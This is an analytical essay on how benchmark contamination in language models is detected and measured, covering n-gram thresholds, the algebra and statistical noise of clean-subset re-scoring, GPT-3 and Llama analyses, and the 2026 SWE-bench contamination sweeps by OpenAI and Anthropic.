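*Infini-gram mini* reports contamination rates for large corpora that anyone can search, so the effect of its threshold can be tested. Its headline rates count only "dirty" items, which have at least 80% of their 50-character strings in the corpus. The table shows how those rates change when "suspicious" items, which have at least 20% but less than 80%, are also counted. DCLM-baseline is a filtered web corpus, and CC-2025-05 is a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025.

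| Benchmark | Corpus | Flagged at 80% | Flagged at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | DCLM-baseline | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| MMLU | DCLM-baseline | 27.7% | 41.9% |
| CoQA | DCLM-baseline | 18.4% | 56.0% |
| HellaSwag | DCLM-baseline | 0% | 34.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | CC-2025-05 | 1.4% | 37.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | CC-2025-05 | 0% | 21.4% |

For SQuAD the cut-off hardly matters, because nearly every passage with a substantial match appears almost whole in the training data. For HellaSwag the contamination rate is either 0% or one-third, depending on the cut-off, so a developer using the stricter one could truthfully report no contamination on a benchmark where Singh and colleagues found some of their largest gains.

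The strict cut-off is reliable for the items it flags. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort the dirty items, and the model classified only 1% to 3% as false positives, depending on the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared word for word with their answers. The paper did not sort the suspicious items, so the number of real leaks among HellaSwag's 34% is unknown.

Rates also vary between corpora under a fixed rule. In Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online table that the team updates, 0.7% of GSM8K is dirty in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. A single page that reproduces the test set could cause such a jump. In an earlier crawl, most of the GSM8K matches came from one dataset built from the benchmark. A rule with a minimum count of 2 could miss this kind of leak.

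### How large the estimated gains were

Singh and colleagues flagged on average more than half the items in eight of the 13 benchmarks for the Llama 1 corpus at the thresholds they chose. For the 65-billion-parameter model, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The estimated gains for the largest Pythia models were roughly 2 to 8 points. The HumanEval estimate is less certain than the BIG-Bench Hard one because HumanEval has only 164 problems and its average z-score was 2.6, compared with 12.1 for BIG-Bench Hard.

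These effects are far larger than those developers had reported. In the team's overview of earlier work, the gains for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and MMLU are about 1 to 3 points. The models differ, so the settings may not explain the whole gap, but the team attributes much of it to false negatives and badly chosen thresholds.

An outside check had seemed to support Meta's figures. Using a different method, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag and 8.7% of MMLU for Llama 2, compared with Meta's 8.4% and 11%. This shows that others can find roughly the same amount of contamination, but both methods may have missed the same partial matches.

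### Is a large effect the mark of a good test?

The case for short n-grams, low thresholds and longest-match depends on the premise that a good metric flags items on which the model does unusually well. That premise fails if the flagged items are simply easier. A model that solves 85% of 300 flagged items and 65% of 700 clean ones scores 71% overall, so its EPG is 6 points whether or not it has seen any of the items before.

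The text in the Pile ends in 2020, so it cannot contain copies of HumanEval, published in 2021, or BIG-Bench Hard, published in 2022. Longest-match still found significant gains on both benchmarks for all three Pythia models. *Infini-gram mini*, searching the same corpus, found no dirty items in either benchmark and only eight suspicious ones among the 1,164 it checked. A leaked test set therefore cannot explain Pythia's higher scores on the flagged items. Some matches may come from older exercises that the benchmark writers also drew on, which could give a real advantage. Others may only mark familiar, easy problems.

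On four other benchmarks published after 2020 (GSM8K, MATH, MBPP and a set of programming-contest problems), the method correctly found no gain for Pythia, but the Pythia models may have been too weak to solve the easier problems. The larger gains for Llama 1 are also ambiguous. The team suggests that larger models benefit more from contamination, but a larger model that has learned to solve the easy half of a benchmark would produce the same curve.

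Singh and colleagues concede that a search over many metrics could favour one that flags easy items, though they think such a metric would be unlikely to work across benchmarks. That reassurance is weak if familiar wording makes items easier on every benchmark. An item in common phrasing is likely to have more chance matches, and it may also be easier for a model to answer. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* selected training documents only by how closely their word frequencies fitted seven benchmarks, and accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit of improvement in the fit.

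Groups of test questions can differ even when researchers control how often each question appears in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted some test questions four times and others 12, 36 or 144 times. After further training, the effect of the planted copies was significant at four and 144 copies but not at 12 or 36. The researchers suspect that the result at four copies reflects differences between the groups of questions.

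Choosing the threshold after seeing the results adds another bias. If contamination had no effect, a single test would still give a *z* above 1.96 about 2.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one such result in 20 independent tests would be about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Neighbouring thresholds flag many of the same items, so the real inflation is smaller, but the highest of many estimates still tends to be too high. The study's best thresholds barely changed between models on the same benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Random noise would not produce this consistency, but a shared set of easy items could. A developer could remove the selection bias by choosing the threshold on half of the items and estimating the gain on the other half, but this would not solve the problem of easy items.

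The premise can also make real leaks look harmless. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the larger Llama models gained less from flagged items than the smaller ones did, probably because they already scored well on the unflagged items. A still stronger model might solve nearly every item anyway and gain nothing from a fully leaked benchmark, in which case this standard would count every flagged item as a false positive.

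Comparing results on the same item with and without exposure keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. In *LeakScale* (2026), Divyansh Singh wrote new programming tasks that a model could not solve without private information. He then trained two versions of each model, exposing each group of tasks to one version but not the other. Exposure raised accuracy for both model families in both of the domains he tested. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also uses a within-item design, adopted after an initial attempt to compare models released before and after a benchmark. Such experiments can show that leaks raise scores, but not which n-gram length or threshold would have detected the leaks.

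### Old models and newer evidence

The team tested Llama 1 and Pythia, both from 2023, without post-training. Later researchers have tended to borrow parts of the method instead of repeating the whole comparison on current models. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a controlled study of machine translation, uses longest-match with 8-grams but takes its threshold from PaLM. That threshold, 70%, is far above any in the table of best values. At this setting, about 10% of the test examples counted as already in the training data.

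Meta's use of the method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* comes closest to a test on larger models, and the pattern is similar. HellaSwag and PIQA again had both a high contamination rate and a high estimated gain. On Natural Questions, Meta flagged 52% of the items but found almost no effect. Meta also chose its thresholds by the size of the gain, so these results share the weakness of the original.

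Newer models may respond differently to the same leak. Llama 1 65B trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio of 20, which researchers treat as the best use of a fixed computing budget. Many current models train on far more text for their size, and *The Contamination Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by Bordt and colleagues that contamination has little or no effect in such models. The number of copies still matters, though. *Train Once, Answer All* found that the effect of 144 copies remained significant after the model had trained on a further five times the compute-optimal amount of data.

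Post-training, however, can revive the advantage a model gets from leaked test items. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, fine-tuning on worked examples revived it more than reinforcement learning did in all but the smallest model. A threshold that a developer chose using the base model may therefore count items as clean even though they help the released model.

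## What re-scoring on the clean subset can and cannot show

After labelling the items, the developer scores the model on the clean subset and compares the result with the published score. *HRM-Text*, a recent example, reports that the larger model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 DROP items with no measured overlap, and concludes that its benchmark results were "unlikely artificially driven by prior exposure".

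Re-scoring relies on the assumptions that the test has found every leaked item and that the clean items are as hard as the flagged ones would have been without a leak. Under these assumptions, if the model does about as well on the clean subset as on the whole benchmark, leakage did not raise the score.

Re-scoring measures a difference in scores, but it assumes, without checking, that the search found the leaks and that the flagged and unflagged items are equally hard. If either assumption is wrong, the estimated performance gain (EPG) can be near zero even on a heavily contaminated benchmark.

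### The algebra of the EPG

Let *c* be the share of items that the test flags. The score on the whole benchmark is then a weighted average of the scores on the two groups:

*whole score = c × flagged score + (1 − c) × clean score*

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives the EPG:

*EPG = c × (flagged score − clean score)*

The EPG is therefore small if the model does equally well on both groups or if the test flags few items. In OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3, the model scored 86.2% on the flagged items of HellaSwag and 79.2% on the clean ones. Despite this 7-point gap, the EPG was only 0.1 because just 152 of 10,042 items were flagged. For Llama 2 70B, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* cites a gap of 7.4 points on the same benchmark with 848 items flagged, which gives an EPG of about 0.6.

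The share of items flagged also limits the EPG. A model can score at most 100 points higher on the flagged items than on the rest, so a test that flags 1% of a benchmark cannot produce an EPG above 1 point. A developer can therefore guarantee a small EPG before running the model by raising the threshold until it flags few items.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally hard items, 400 of which have leaked. The model solves 50% of the items it has not seen and 80% of the leaked ones, so it scores 62% instead of 50%, a true inflation of 12 points. If the test flags exactly the 400 leaked items, the EPG is 0.4 × (80 − 50) = 12, which matches the true inflation.

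Now suppose the test catches only 10% of the leaked items and flags nothing else. The clean subset has 960 items, 360 of them leaked, and the model solves 588, or 61.25%. The EPG is 0.75 points, and the developer reports that contamination made almost no difference.

If the test also flags 30% of the unleaked items, the clean subset shrinks to 780 items but still contains all 360 missed leaks. The model solves 498, or 63.8%. The EPG is now about −1.8, as if contamination had lowered the score. This could happen if the leaks were mostly retyped, like the forum post with the bakery problem, while many of the unleaked items contained stock phrases or quoted well-known texts.

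The table adds some intermediate cases.

| Leaked items flagged | Unleaked items flagged | Size of clean subset | Clean score | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 600 | 50.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 0% | 640 | 51.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 0% | 800 | 57.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0% | 960 | 61.25 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 10% | 900 | 62.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 780 | 63.8 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 30% | 460 | 52.6 | 9.4 |

A second formula explains the pattern. Let *g* be the gain on each leaked item, *p* the share of leaked items in the whole benchmark, and *q* their share in the clean subset. If all items are equally hard, then

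*EPG = g × (p − q)*

The true inflation is *g × p*, so the EPG underestimates it by *g × q*, the inflation that remains in the clean score. A test that finds half of the leaks recovers less than half of the inflation (4.5 points out of 12), because the missed leaks raise the clean score. A test that flags leaked and unleaked items at the same rate gives an EPG of zero, however large the leak.

False positives do much less harm if the test finds most of the leaks. If it flags 90% of leaked items and 30% of clean ones, the EPG is still 9.4 points, although the smaller clean subset makes the estimate noisier. This is a good argument for a permissive rule like OpenAI's single-match rule for GPT-3, provided the leaks are close enough to the original wording for the rule to find them.

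### When the two groups differ in difficulty

Suppose the test is perfect, but the leaked items happen to be harder. Without the leak, the model would solve 32% of them and 62% of the others, for an overall score of 50%. The leak raises its score on the leaked items by 30 points, to 62%, which matches its score on the others. The EPG is therefore zero, although the leak has raised the overall score by 12 points, as before.

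A difference in difficulty between flagged and clean items adds *c × d* to the EPG, where *d* is how much better the model would have done on the flagged items than on the clean ones without any leak. The EPG is therefore too high if the flagged items are easier and too low if they are harder. Familiar wording may make them easier, but a rule that needs only one match flags long items more often, and long problems may be harder.

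The two scores do not separate *d* from the effect of a leak, so Singh and colleagues describe all such after-the-fact comparisons, including their own, as correlational.

### How large the noise is

Both scores are also averages over a limited number of items. With scores written as fractions, the standard error of the EPG is approximately

*SE = c × √[ F(1 − F) ÷ n*₁ *+ C(1 − C) ÷ n*₂ *]*

where *F* and *C* are the flagged and clean scores and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items in each group. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

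Suppose that 66 of HumanEval's 164 problems have leaked, that the contamination test finds them all, and that the model solves 60% of the leaked problems and 50% of the rest. The EPG is 4 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10. The developer could truthfully report no significant effect, even though a 4-point gain can change a model's rank. With the same percentages on a benchmark of 10,000 items, the standard error would be 0.4 and the effect would be clearly significant.

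Reports often leave out results that are not significant, so readers cannot tell whether a benchmark had too few examples or had plenty and showed no significant effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* excludes such benchmarks from its table, in some cases because the clean or contaminated set was too small. Reporting an interval for each benchmark would let readers distinguish the two cases.

Grading errors can shrink the EPG further. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that an error in a widely used evaluation program made it accept only about 70% of the reference solutions to MATH. A model that recited a leaked solution perfectly would have been marked wrong about 30% of the time. If a grader rejected 30% of all correct answers at random, the EPG in the worked example would fall from 12 points to 8.4.

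### What OpenAI found for GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 analysis of GPT-3 set the pattern for later reports, and it is unusually easy to check because OpenAI published the counts and scores for both clean and flagged items. OpenAI treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the full score as a sign that the model might have overfitted to items it had seen. These percentages are relative to the full score, so they can make tiny changes look large. For example, a fall from about 0.4% to 0.3% on a word-reversal task counts as a 26% decrease.

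The table gives five of the results in points, with standard errors calculated from the published counts. For DROP and QuAC, which give partial credit, it shows the largest possible standard error.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Whole score | Clean score | EPG | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
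| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 | 8.1 |

The PIQA gap is too large to be noise, but OpenAI doubted that memorisation caused it. The test labels were hidden, and the benchmark came out after OpenAI had collected its training data, although that data did contain some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used. A model one twenty-fifth the size, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI suspected that the items copied from web pages were easier, but could not prove it, so it marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

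OpenAI also put an asterisk on its result for Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It reports in the main text that the search flagged 45% of the items and that the clean score was 2.6% lower, but its detailed table lists 164 of 273 items (60%) as dirty. On the table's figures, the gap equals its standard error, so the data are consistent with anything from contamination slightly lowering the score to contamination inflating it by 7 points. Reading the matches gave better evidence of a leak, because it showed that 132 of the problems were in the training data in another format.

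On DROP, where the matches were false positives, the clean score was still 7 points lower. OpenAI attributed this to differences between the few remaining items and the rest. On QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, the clean score was almost 10 points higher, but it came from only 38 items.

Scores on most of the other benchmarks barely changed, and the size of the change did not correlate with the share of items flagged. OpenAI concluded that either its method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on scores. It acknowledged that the clean items might be easier, which could hide a gain from memorisation, but thought this unlikely because so many of the changes were near zero and small models showed the same changes.

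The comparison with small models is the stronger of these arguments. If a small model that memorises little shows the same gap, difficulty is the likelier cause, although the two models may not find the same items hard. The number of near-zero shifts is less reassuring. Difficulty is unlikely to cancel out memorisation on dozens of benchmarks, but a search that flags leaked and unleaked items at similar rates would give an EPG near zero on every one.

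Google repeated the analysis in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Among the benchmarks where it could compare scores, only PIQA and ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, had clean scores more than 1% lower. Google pointed out that both ask for the best continuation of a text, so having seen a complete sentence in training could help. OpenAI's explanation, that the copied PIQA items are easier, fits Google's result equally well.

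### A small gap on a leaked benchmark

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited test items that were not in its prompt, which makes it possible to try the clean-subset argument on a model that had clearly seen the test. It had very high scores on several of the benchmarks it recited. The table uses the scores in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and treats every recited item as flagged. The last column shows how far the score falls when every recited item counts as wrong.

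| Benchmark | Recited | Whole score | Score on the other items | EPG | Fall if recited items count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 86.5 | 4.7 | 74.0 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the model could recite 85% of the test questions with their answers, yet the EPG is only 1.3 points. The EPG would be small if the model could have answered nearly all of the questions anyway. It would also be small if the model had seen the questions it did not recite, which is possible because the recitation test counts only complete, word-for-word copies.

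The clean subset of HumanEval has only six problems, and the model solved all of them. A model able to solve only 61% of such problems would still get all six right 5% of the time, so an EPG of zero here is compatible with an inflation of more than 30 points. Counting every recited item as wrong, on the other hand, overstates the inflation.

### When a small gap is good evidence

Re-scoring is still useful despite these failures. Suppose all items are equally hard, 40% of them have leaked, and the search finds 90% of the leaks with no false positives. The EPG then recovers 84% of the true inflation, so an EPG of 0.5 points would mean an inflation of about 0.6 points. On a large benchmark, the confidence interval would be narrow enough to exclude an inflation of several points.

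LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, comes close to this in the GPT-3 results. OpenAI judged much of the contamination to be genuine, and both groups had more than 2,000 items. The EPG was 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. OpenAI noted that its fill-in-the-blank format ruled out the simplest kind of memorisation, which gives a reason for the small effect. The result does not show that a prompt format closer to the text in the corpus would be as little affected by contamination.

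The argument is much weaker when a developer reports only the EPG. To judge it, a reader needs the number of flagged items, both scores, the interval, and some evidence of how many real leaks the search finds. Re-scoring at many thresholds would also show whether the result depends on the choice of threshold.

### Changing the training data instead

A researcher who can retrain the model can avoid differences in difficulty by keeping the test items the same and changing the training data. DataComp-LM did this by searching its web corpus for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag together with at least one of its answer options, deleting the matching text, and training a second 7-billion-parameter model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so these small rises mean little, but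 the scores would have fallen if the deleted text had been providing a large benefit.

The team also re-scored its original model with Llama 2's cut-offs. The clean and full scores were close on most benchmarks. HellaSwag was a notable exception at the 20% cut-off, although deleting the leaked HellaSwag text had not lowered the score. The gap may therefore reflect easier items or familiar short phrases rather than copied questions. But the deletion used a different search, which required the question text, so partial and reworded copies could have stayed in the corpus.

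*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used both re-scoring and retraining without the overlapping text to check whether contamination explained a new data filter's advantage over random selection. For nine of its 12 tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample, so re-scoring could hardly have changed those results. Retraining is a better check. The paper concludes that contamination is "ruled out at both ends", but this holds only for copies that its searches could find.

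Google did the opposite and added related text. For *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, it fine-tuned the models for another hundred steps on website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set and that it had left out of pre-training. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini Pro then scored 89.6% on the validation set and Gemini Ultra 96.0%. Google's published scores were 84.7% and 87.8%, but with ten examples, so the difference is only a rough guide to the gain. Ultra was 7.5 points behind GPT-4 in the published results, but 3.7 points ahead after the extra steps, when both models were given one example.

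The extracts corresponded to training questions, but the score came from validation questions, so a search for the validation questions could have missed text that raised the score substantially. Google took the result as a sign that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on what is in the training data. For Gemini 1.5, according to Singh and colleagues, Google fine-tuned on HumanEval questions reformatted as JSON, and this also had a significant effect.

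In experiments like these, the researcher knows which items have leaked, so the result does not depend on searching for them. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a careful example. The researchers continued training a small Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with 200 SQuAD items, held back 200 other SQuAD items, and trained a matching model without the leak. The original model might already have seen SQuAD, so they claim to measure only the effect of the additional exposure.

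An audit can miss the effect of a known leak. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* measured how much better each model scored on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for the clean model it was fine-tuned from. The resulting effect was 18.7 points after fine-tuning on the leaked test set and −1.2 after fine-tuning only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. In one condition with a smaller dose of contamination, the effect averaged 6.2 points and the audit flagged only 62% of the eight contaminated models, so a negative result from a single model would be weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

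Scores can also fall as leakage increases. Jiang and colleagues added up to 20 copies of test sets to the training data of small GPT-2 models. On three of four benchmarks, scores rose at first and began to fall at around ten copies. At 20 copies, some were below those of the uncontaminated model. An EPG of zero or less can therefore be accurate even for a model that has seen the test many times.

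The effect also depends on later training. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), planted leaks raised GPT-2's code-generation results straight after pre-training by between 4% and 152% on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to the reference code. Large-scale fine-tuning then removed the advantage. The post-training experiments described earlier had the opposite result, so a developer who adds or removes leaks to measure their effect has to test the fully trained model that people will use.

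## Reporting every threshold instead of one, as tried on SWE-bench in 2026

A threshold sweep reports a model's score at every threshold, so readers can see whether the result depends on the choice of threshold. Anthropic published a sweep in April 2026 for three versions of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it no longer reported scores on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination.

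### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). The model solves the problem if the patched code passes the tests that came with the original human fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that OpenAI kept in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

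The screening missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests require a detail that isn't in the problem description. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. Other tests check features that the description omits.

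OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter. For every problem, OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the reference fix and used it to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the reference fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems.

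Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because having seen the original fix helps most when the tests demand something the description omits.

The published examples vary in strength. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the condition that the fix had added, which is hard to explain unless it was trained on the fix or later versions of the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that another fix had deleted. Those lines had been in the project's public source code, so quoting them shows that the model was trained on the project's code, but not that it was trained on the fix. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems were contaminated or estimate how much contamination raised any model's score.

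OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks and no complete reference fix. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the 731 public problems were judged broken in a review with AI agents, and 249 by human engineers. The faults were again in the tests and descriptions. This second review did not measure contamination.

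### How Anthropic's sweep works

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, even though it had filtered its training data. On one problem, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the reference fix. Anthropic wanted to know whether memorisation explained the model's large lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

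Its method examines the model's answers instead of the training corpus. An auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the reference fix and gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the model memorised the fix. Copied code counts as evidence where other solutions were possible, as do matching distinctive comments. The auditor is told to discount any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the reference fix.

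Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison. If any attempt exceeded the threshold, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models. It then re-scored Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the remaining problems, and repeated this across the whole range of thresholds.

At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column shows the full lead minus 3.5 points.

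| Benchmark | Problems in the sweep | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 | 20.9 |

The lead stayed substantial at the other thresholds, but the curves became erratic at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 problems remained.

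Anthropic calls 0.7 a "high-recall" setting, meaning that it should catch most memorised problems. A problem at 0.6 would stay in, even though it would more likely than not be memorised if the auditor's probabilities were accurate. But the filter is stricter than the threshold suggests, because one suspicious attempt is enough to remove a problem. Suppose three models made five attempts each and the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of innocent patches. If those errors were independent, the filter would remove 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14% of the problems even if no model had memorised anything, so the 8–15% is not a contamination rate.

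### What a change of 3.5 points means

The algebra is the same as for the estimated performance gain. If *r* is the share of problems removed, then

*narrowing of the lead = r × (lead on removed problems − lead on kept problems)*

A narrowing of 3.5 points means the lead was 23 points larger on the removed problems than on the others if 15% of problems were removed, and 44 points larger if 8% were removed.

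Anthropic reports that as the threshold rises and flagged problems are added back, the scores of the two older models fall while Mythos Preview's stays roughly level. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models could not solve unaided. One would also expect this pattern if Mythos Preview were simply better at hard problems.

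The number of problems removed also limits how far the lead can fall. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 24.4 points, or about 178 problems. Removing 15% of the benchmark removes about 110 problems. Even if Mythos Preview had solved all of those and Opus 4.6 none, a lead of 11 points would remain. The Pro result at a threshold of 0.7 therefore could not have shown that memorisation explained the whole lead, whichever problems the auditor had flagged. Lower thresholds remove more problems, so that part of the curve is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, where the lead is about 66 problems, removing 15% could have eliminated it.

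### A simulated lead that survives

In *anthropic-error*, the GitHub user kmdupr33 published a short program that simulates a lead due entirely to memorisation and plots it at every threshold. The lead hardly changes, which seems to show that Anthropic's sweep could not have detected the problem it was meant to find.

The simulated benchmark has 500 problems. "Opus" solves about 400 of them, chosen at random. "Mythos" solves the same 400 and half of the remaining 100, for a lead of about ten points. Every problem has a random memorisation probability between 0.05 and 0.9. For the 50 problems that only "Mythos" solves, the program raises that model's probability by 0.1 to 0.65, capped at 0.9, to represent memorisation that is partly detected.

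But the program departs from Anthropic's rule by filtering each model's problems using that model's own probabilities, so a memorised problem is dropped from the "Mythos" score but counts as a failure for "Opus". Even a perfect detector would leave "Mythos" ahead. With all 50 memorised problems removed from its score, "Mythos" would get 400 out of 450, or 88.9%, while "Opus" would get 400 out of 500, or 80%. The 8.9-point gap would come entirely from scoring the two models on different problems.

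The table compares the expected lead under the two rules, calculated from the probabilities in the program.

| Threshold | Problems kept under Anthropic's rule | Lead if each model is filtered separately | Lead under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 189 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 8.9 | 0.2 |

Under Anthropic's rule, the sweep would have exposed the simulated memorisation. The simulation removes more problems at 0.7 than Anthropic's auditor did, but the lead shrinks quickly even at a similar rate of removal. At a threshold of 0.82, which removes about 14% of the simulated problems, it has already fallen from 10 points to 5.4. The objection fails as written. (The caption to Anthropic's figure could be read as keeping a problem if any one model's probability is low enough, but the main text clearly describes removing it if any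 attempt is flagged.)

Removing the same problems for every model is the right way to compare them, but Anthropic's reason for doing so is not quite right. Anthropic calls this "conservative against Claude Mythos Preview" because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorised. That can lower Mythos Preview's own score, but it need not reduce its lead. If the filter removed 25 Verified problems that both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had solved, the lead would still be about 66 problems, but out of 475 instead of 500, so it would rise from 13.1 to 13.8 percentage points. Removing a problem that only Opus 4.6 had solved would widen the lead further. A harder test of the lead would remove, for all models, only the problems flagged in Mythos Preview's attempts.

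### What a sweep leaves untested

Reporting results at every cut-off removes one of the developer's choices, because they can no longer report only the most convenient cut-off. Where the cut-off decides the result, as it did for HellaSwag, readers can see where the conclusion changes.

The detector sets the order in which problems drop out, and moving the threshold does not change that order. In the simulated benchmark, with its 50 memorised problems and ten-point lead, the effect of removing the same problems for both models depends on this order. If the detector ranks the memorised problems highest, removing the top 50 eliminates the lead. If it ranks problems at random, the lead stays at about ten points at every threshold. If it ranks the memorised problems lowest, the lead grows to 50 out of 250, or 20 points, once 250 other problems have been removed.

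A flat curve may therefore mean either that the model gained little from memorisation or that the detector cannot identify the memorisation that helped the model.

The simulation avoids this difficulty by assuming that memorised problems get higher probabilities. Whether Anthropic's auditor gives them higher probabilities has to be tested. Anthropic concedes that its detectors are imperfect but reports no error rates. It could have estimated some by running the auditor on patches for problems written after the training data ended, where any flag would be a false positive, and on patches from a model deliberately trained on the reference fixes.

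The auditor could plausibly miss memorisation that matters, because it looks for patches that resemble the reference fix, and a model can benefit from a leak without copying the fix. In OpenAI's `edit_only` example, the useful knowledge was the name of a parameter. A model that remembered the name could write the surrounding code itself, and its patch might look original. The same would be true of a model that remembered only which file to change.

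OpenAI's review suggests a check that does not depend on resemblance. Its engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 500 Verified problems and described such problems as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so on average it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

This does not prove memorisation, because the 82 include problems that o3 solved in some of its runs, and a strong model may guess an unstated function name from the conventions of the surrounding code. But having seen the fix would help most on these problems. If much of the 13-point lead came from them, a low memorisation probability from the auditor would be less reassuring. A developer could publish each model's score on the faulty and sound problems separately.

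The sweep also varies only the threshold. It keeps the auditor's instructions, the model behind the auditor, the rule for comments and the number of attempts fixed, though each could change which problems get flagged. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so most outsiders could not collect patches from it and try a different detector.

A stable lead also doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate. If all three models had memorised the same problems, their scores would all be too high, but the differences between them might barely change. The plot compares only Claude models. Mythos Preview also leads GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, 77.8% to 57.7%, but OpenAI produced the GPT-5.4 score without the same screening.

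### Anthropic's evidence from other benchmarks

Besides the sweep, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on internal coding benchmarks that are in no training corpus. In principle this is better evidence than the sweep, because it doesn't depend on a detector that might miss leaks. If the lead over Opus 4.6 were just as large on unseen problems of similar difficulty, memorisation would explain little of the lead on SWE-bench.

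However, the discussion of contamination does not name these benchmarks or give their scores, so readers cannot make that comparison. A gain on private problems shows that the model became better at programming, but without knowing the size of the gain, readers cannot tell how many of the 13.1 points on Verified came from that improvement.

The card does report results on one test that Mythos Preview could not have seen, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Claude models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Such a large gain on new problems makes it more plausible that the programming gains are mostly real, although writing proofs is a different skill from repairing software.

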